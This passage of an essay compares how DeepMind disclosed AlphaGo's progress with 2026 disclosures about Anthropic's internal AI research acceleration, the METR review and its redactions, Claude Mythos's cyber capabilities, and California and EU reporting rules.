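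Some people argue that AI progress looks sudden mainly because labs decide when to reveal it, and AlphaGo gives them a good example. DeepMind's ratings are consistent with fairly steady improvement from late 2014 to the end of 2016, but the public learned of it in three stages: the *Nature* paper, the match in Seoul and the Master games. Outsiders who see only the successes a lab chooses to report, each months in the making, will tend to think that progress is faster and more erratic than it is.

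But more disclosure helps only people who are willing to change their forecasts, and many outsiders would have been surprised anyway. According to *Learning to Play*, games researchers had widely regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and many master's theses had seemed to confirm it. That belief persisted even after evidence against it was published. Hassabis knew all the internal results and still found AlphaGo stronger than he had perhaps expected. After January, when anyone could read how the program worked, nearly every professional who made a prediction still expected Lee to win.

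### Openness about strength and openness about method

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gives the general argument about what labs should disclose. He thanks Hassabis, among others, for comments on the paper. He treats openness as separate choices. A lab can be open about its science and code, its safety methods, its goals, or its capabilities, meaning what its systems can do and what it expects from them next.

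Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare, but openness about science and code also lets rivals catch up. If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more labs end up near the front and the leader finds it harder to slow down. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to build and can be added only once the rest of the system works. A lab with a one-year lead could stop to build it and still be ahead, while a lab with a three-month lead would be overtaken by a rival that might be less careful.

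DeepMind's lead in October 2015 was perhaps 7 to 13 months, and publishing its paper probably shortened that lead. The paper disclosed AlphaGo's strength and its method on the same day. Following Bostrom's distinction, DeepMind could have published AlphaGo's ratings throughout 2015 while withholding the value network. Forecasters would have had the information they needed, while Facebook and the developers of Zen would have had to find the method themselves.

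In practice it is hard to disclose one without the other. Rivals who see a rating climb by 170 points a month learn that something works, and this alone may persuade a company to pay for a competing project, as the *Nature* paper may have done with Dwango and Tencent. Bostrom accepts that openness about capabilities could also intensify a race under some assumptions, but he thinks better foresight would probably do more good than harm.

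He also gives a safety reason for letting outsiders in. Developers get clear feedback about whether a system is capable, but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety can last longer. Outside experts may be better placed to notice it.

### Anthropic's internal progress

When Bostrom wrote, most leading developers published freely. By 2026 they were more guarded, and outsiders depended on special arrangements to learn about work inside a lab. One of the most extensive was between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

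METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

The public got this conclusion on 5 November, a week after METR's access ended, but much less of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is Bostrom's argument against openness about science. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

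METR's position resembles that of Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match under a non-disclosure agreement. In both cases the public had to trust an outsider whom the company had given access. DeepMind published the games three months later, so any strong player could then check Manning's account, but nobody can yet check the redacted evidence about Anthropic.

The main evidence that METR could publish is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The published figures support some acceleration, but its size is uncertain.

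Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at a model called Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the jump becomes a steeper line, much as AlphaGo's apparent leap in January 2016 does in DeepMind's ratings.

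The companies' reports can also be less clear than what they know. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but "not yet" suggests that the figure was well below 2.

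METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that possibility 113 days after 15 July, compared with the 110 days DeepMind kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret.

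A report without redactions can still leave out a great deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no redactions that needed comment. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could see only in summary.

The reaction in November also suggests that disclosure does not prevent surprise. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up in the document accompanying its model Opus 5.5. METR's figure still surprised many readers, including people at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and says that people inside the labs had been warning everyone for some time. But those warnings were easy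 to discount, because the labs benefit when people think their technology is powerful.

### Mythos and OpenAI's mathematics

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's account alone. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

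*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks to estimate the size of the step. Most of them test whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known weakness in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AlphaGo, judged by its games against people, was about two years ahead at Bostrom's rate.

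Some sceptics had said that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they were partly right, because some of the tests had used an early internal version of Mythos that was about equal to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Professional Go players made a similar mistake in 2016 when they judged AlphaGo by its games from October 2015.

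Hardware and money make the Mythos result harder to interpret, as they did AlphaGo's. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the jump, lists a larger training run as a likely cause, though the estimated amount of computing was roughly in line with the long-term trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that the ability to build a model that large was itself close to a trend break. Brundage had made much the same argument about AlphaGo's processors.

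Epoch AI was less certain that Mythos was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much effort. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

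A lab can announce a result quickly without releasing the system, as OpenAI did with its best-known mathematics result of 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad held its two exams on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and that it did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. It published the solutions but little about the method. Forecasters could therefore revise their estimates within days, while rivals learned mainly that such a result was possible. Bostrom's argument favours something close to this combination.

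| Result | Known inside the lab by | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | 9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | 110 days |
| AlphaGo Zero learns without human games | 7 April 2017 | 18 October 2017 | 194 days |
| OpenAI's model reaches gold-medal standard | 16 July 2025 at the earliest | 19 July 2025 | 3 days at most |
| Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold | 15 July 2026, when the models existed | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |

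The last row is the least comparable, because it dates an outside judgement about the models that Anthropic may not have shared in July. The OpenAI delay is short partly because the exam had a fixed date. The table shows how long each lab took to announce its achievement, not how long it had been making progress towards it.

### Reporting duties

METR could examine Anthropic because the company invited it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the public gets most of its information about AI and its risks from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

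Few laws cover models that a company uses only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, comes closest. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law.

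Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to models that a company places on the market. Under the Act's preamble, a company's own model does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exception covers an unreleased model that helps build the next commercial one.

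Neither law requires a company to publish how capable its internal models are. California officials may learn of a danger within about three months, but forecasters would learn nothing from the summaries. A harmless advance like AlphaGo would not appear in them.

### Where the comparison fails

Go had a public scale of playing strength, and a program's place on it depended on games that anyone could watch. The indices for AI models combine benchmarks that distinguish less well between models as scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI found that this had hidden part of the difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. AlphaGo's lopsided tournament against other programs had the same defect, but DeepMind could switch to handicap games or invite a professional to play. A benchmark on which models score near the maximum has no equally simple replacement.

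Go was also a single task, so a forecaster could name an event and a date. A model in 2026 does thousands of tasks, and its progress may be uneven even between closely related ones. Mythos, for example, may have improved sharply at writing exploits but barely at finding weaknesses. A monthly report on such a model would need many numbers, and the lab would have some freedom to choose which to put first.

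The same delay may also hide more progress than it used to. AlphaGo did not help its engineers design the next version, while METR thinks that AI now causes most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a 110-day delay hides as much progress as a 209-day delay did at the earlier rate. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, it hides as much as a 154-day delay did.

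Releasing AlphaGo in October 2015 could not have harmed anyone. DeepMind's silence protected its plans but gave the public less warning of AI's progress. A model that can break into computers could do harm, so a lab may have good reason to restrict it or to withhold details that would help a careless rival. But those details are also worth money to the lab, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. Outsiders who cannot see the redacted evidence cannot judge how much of it was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.
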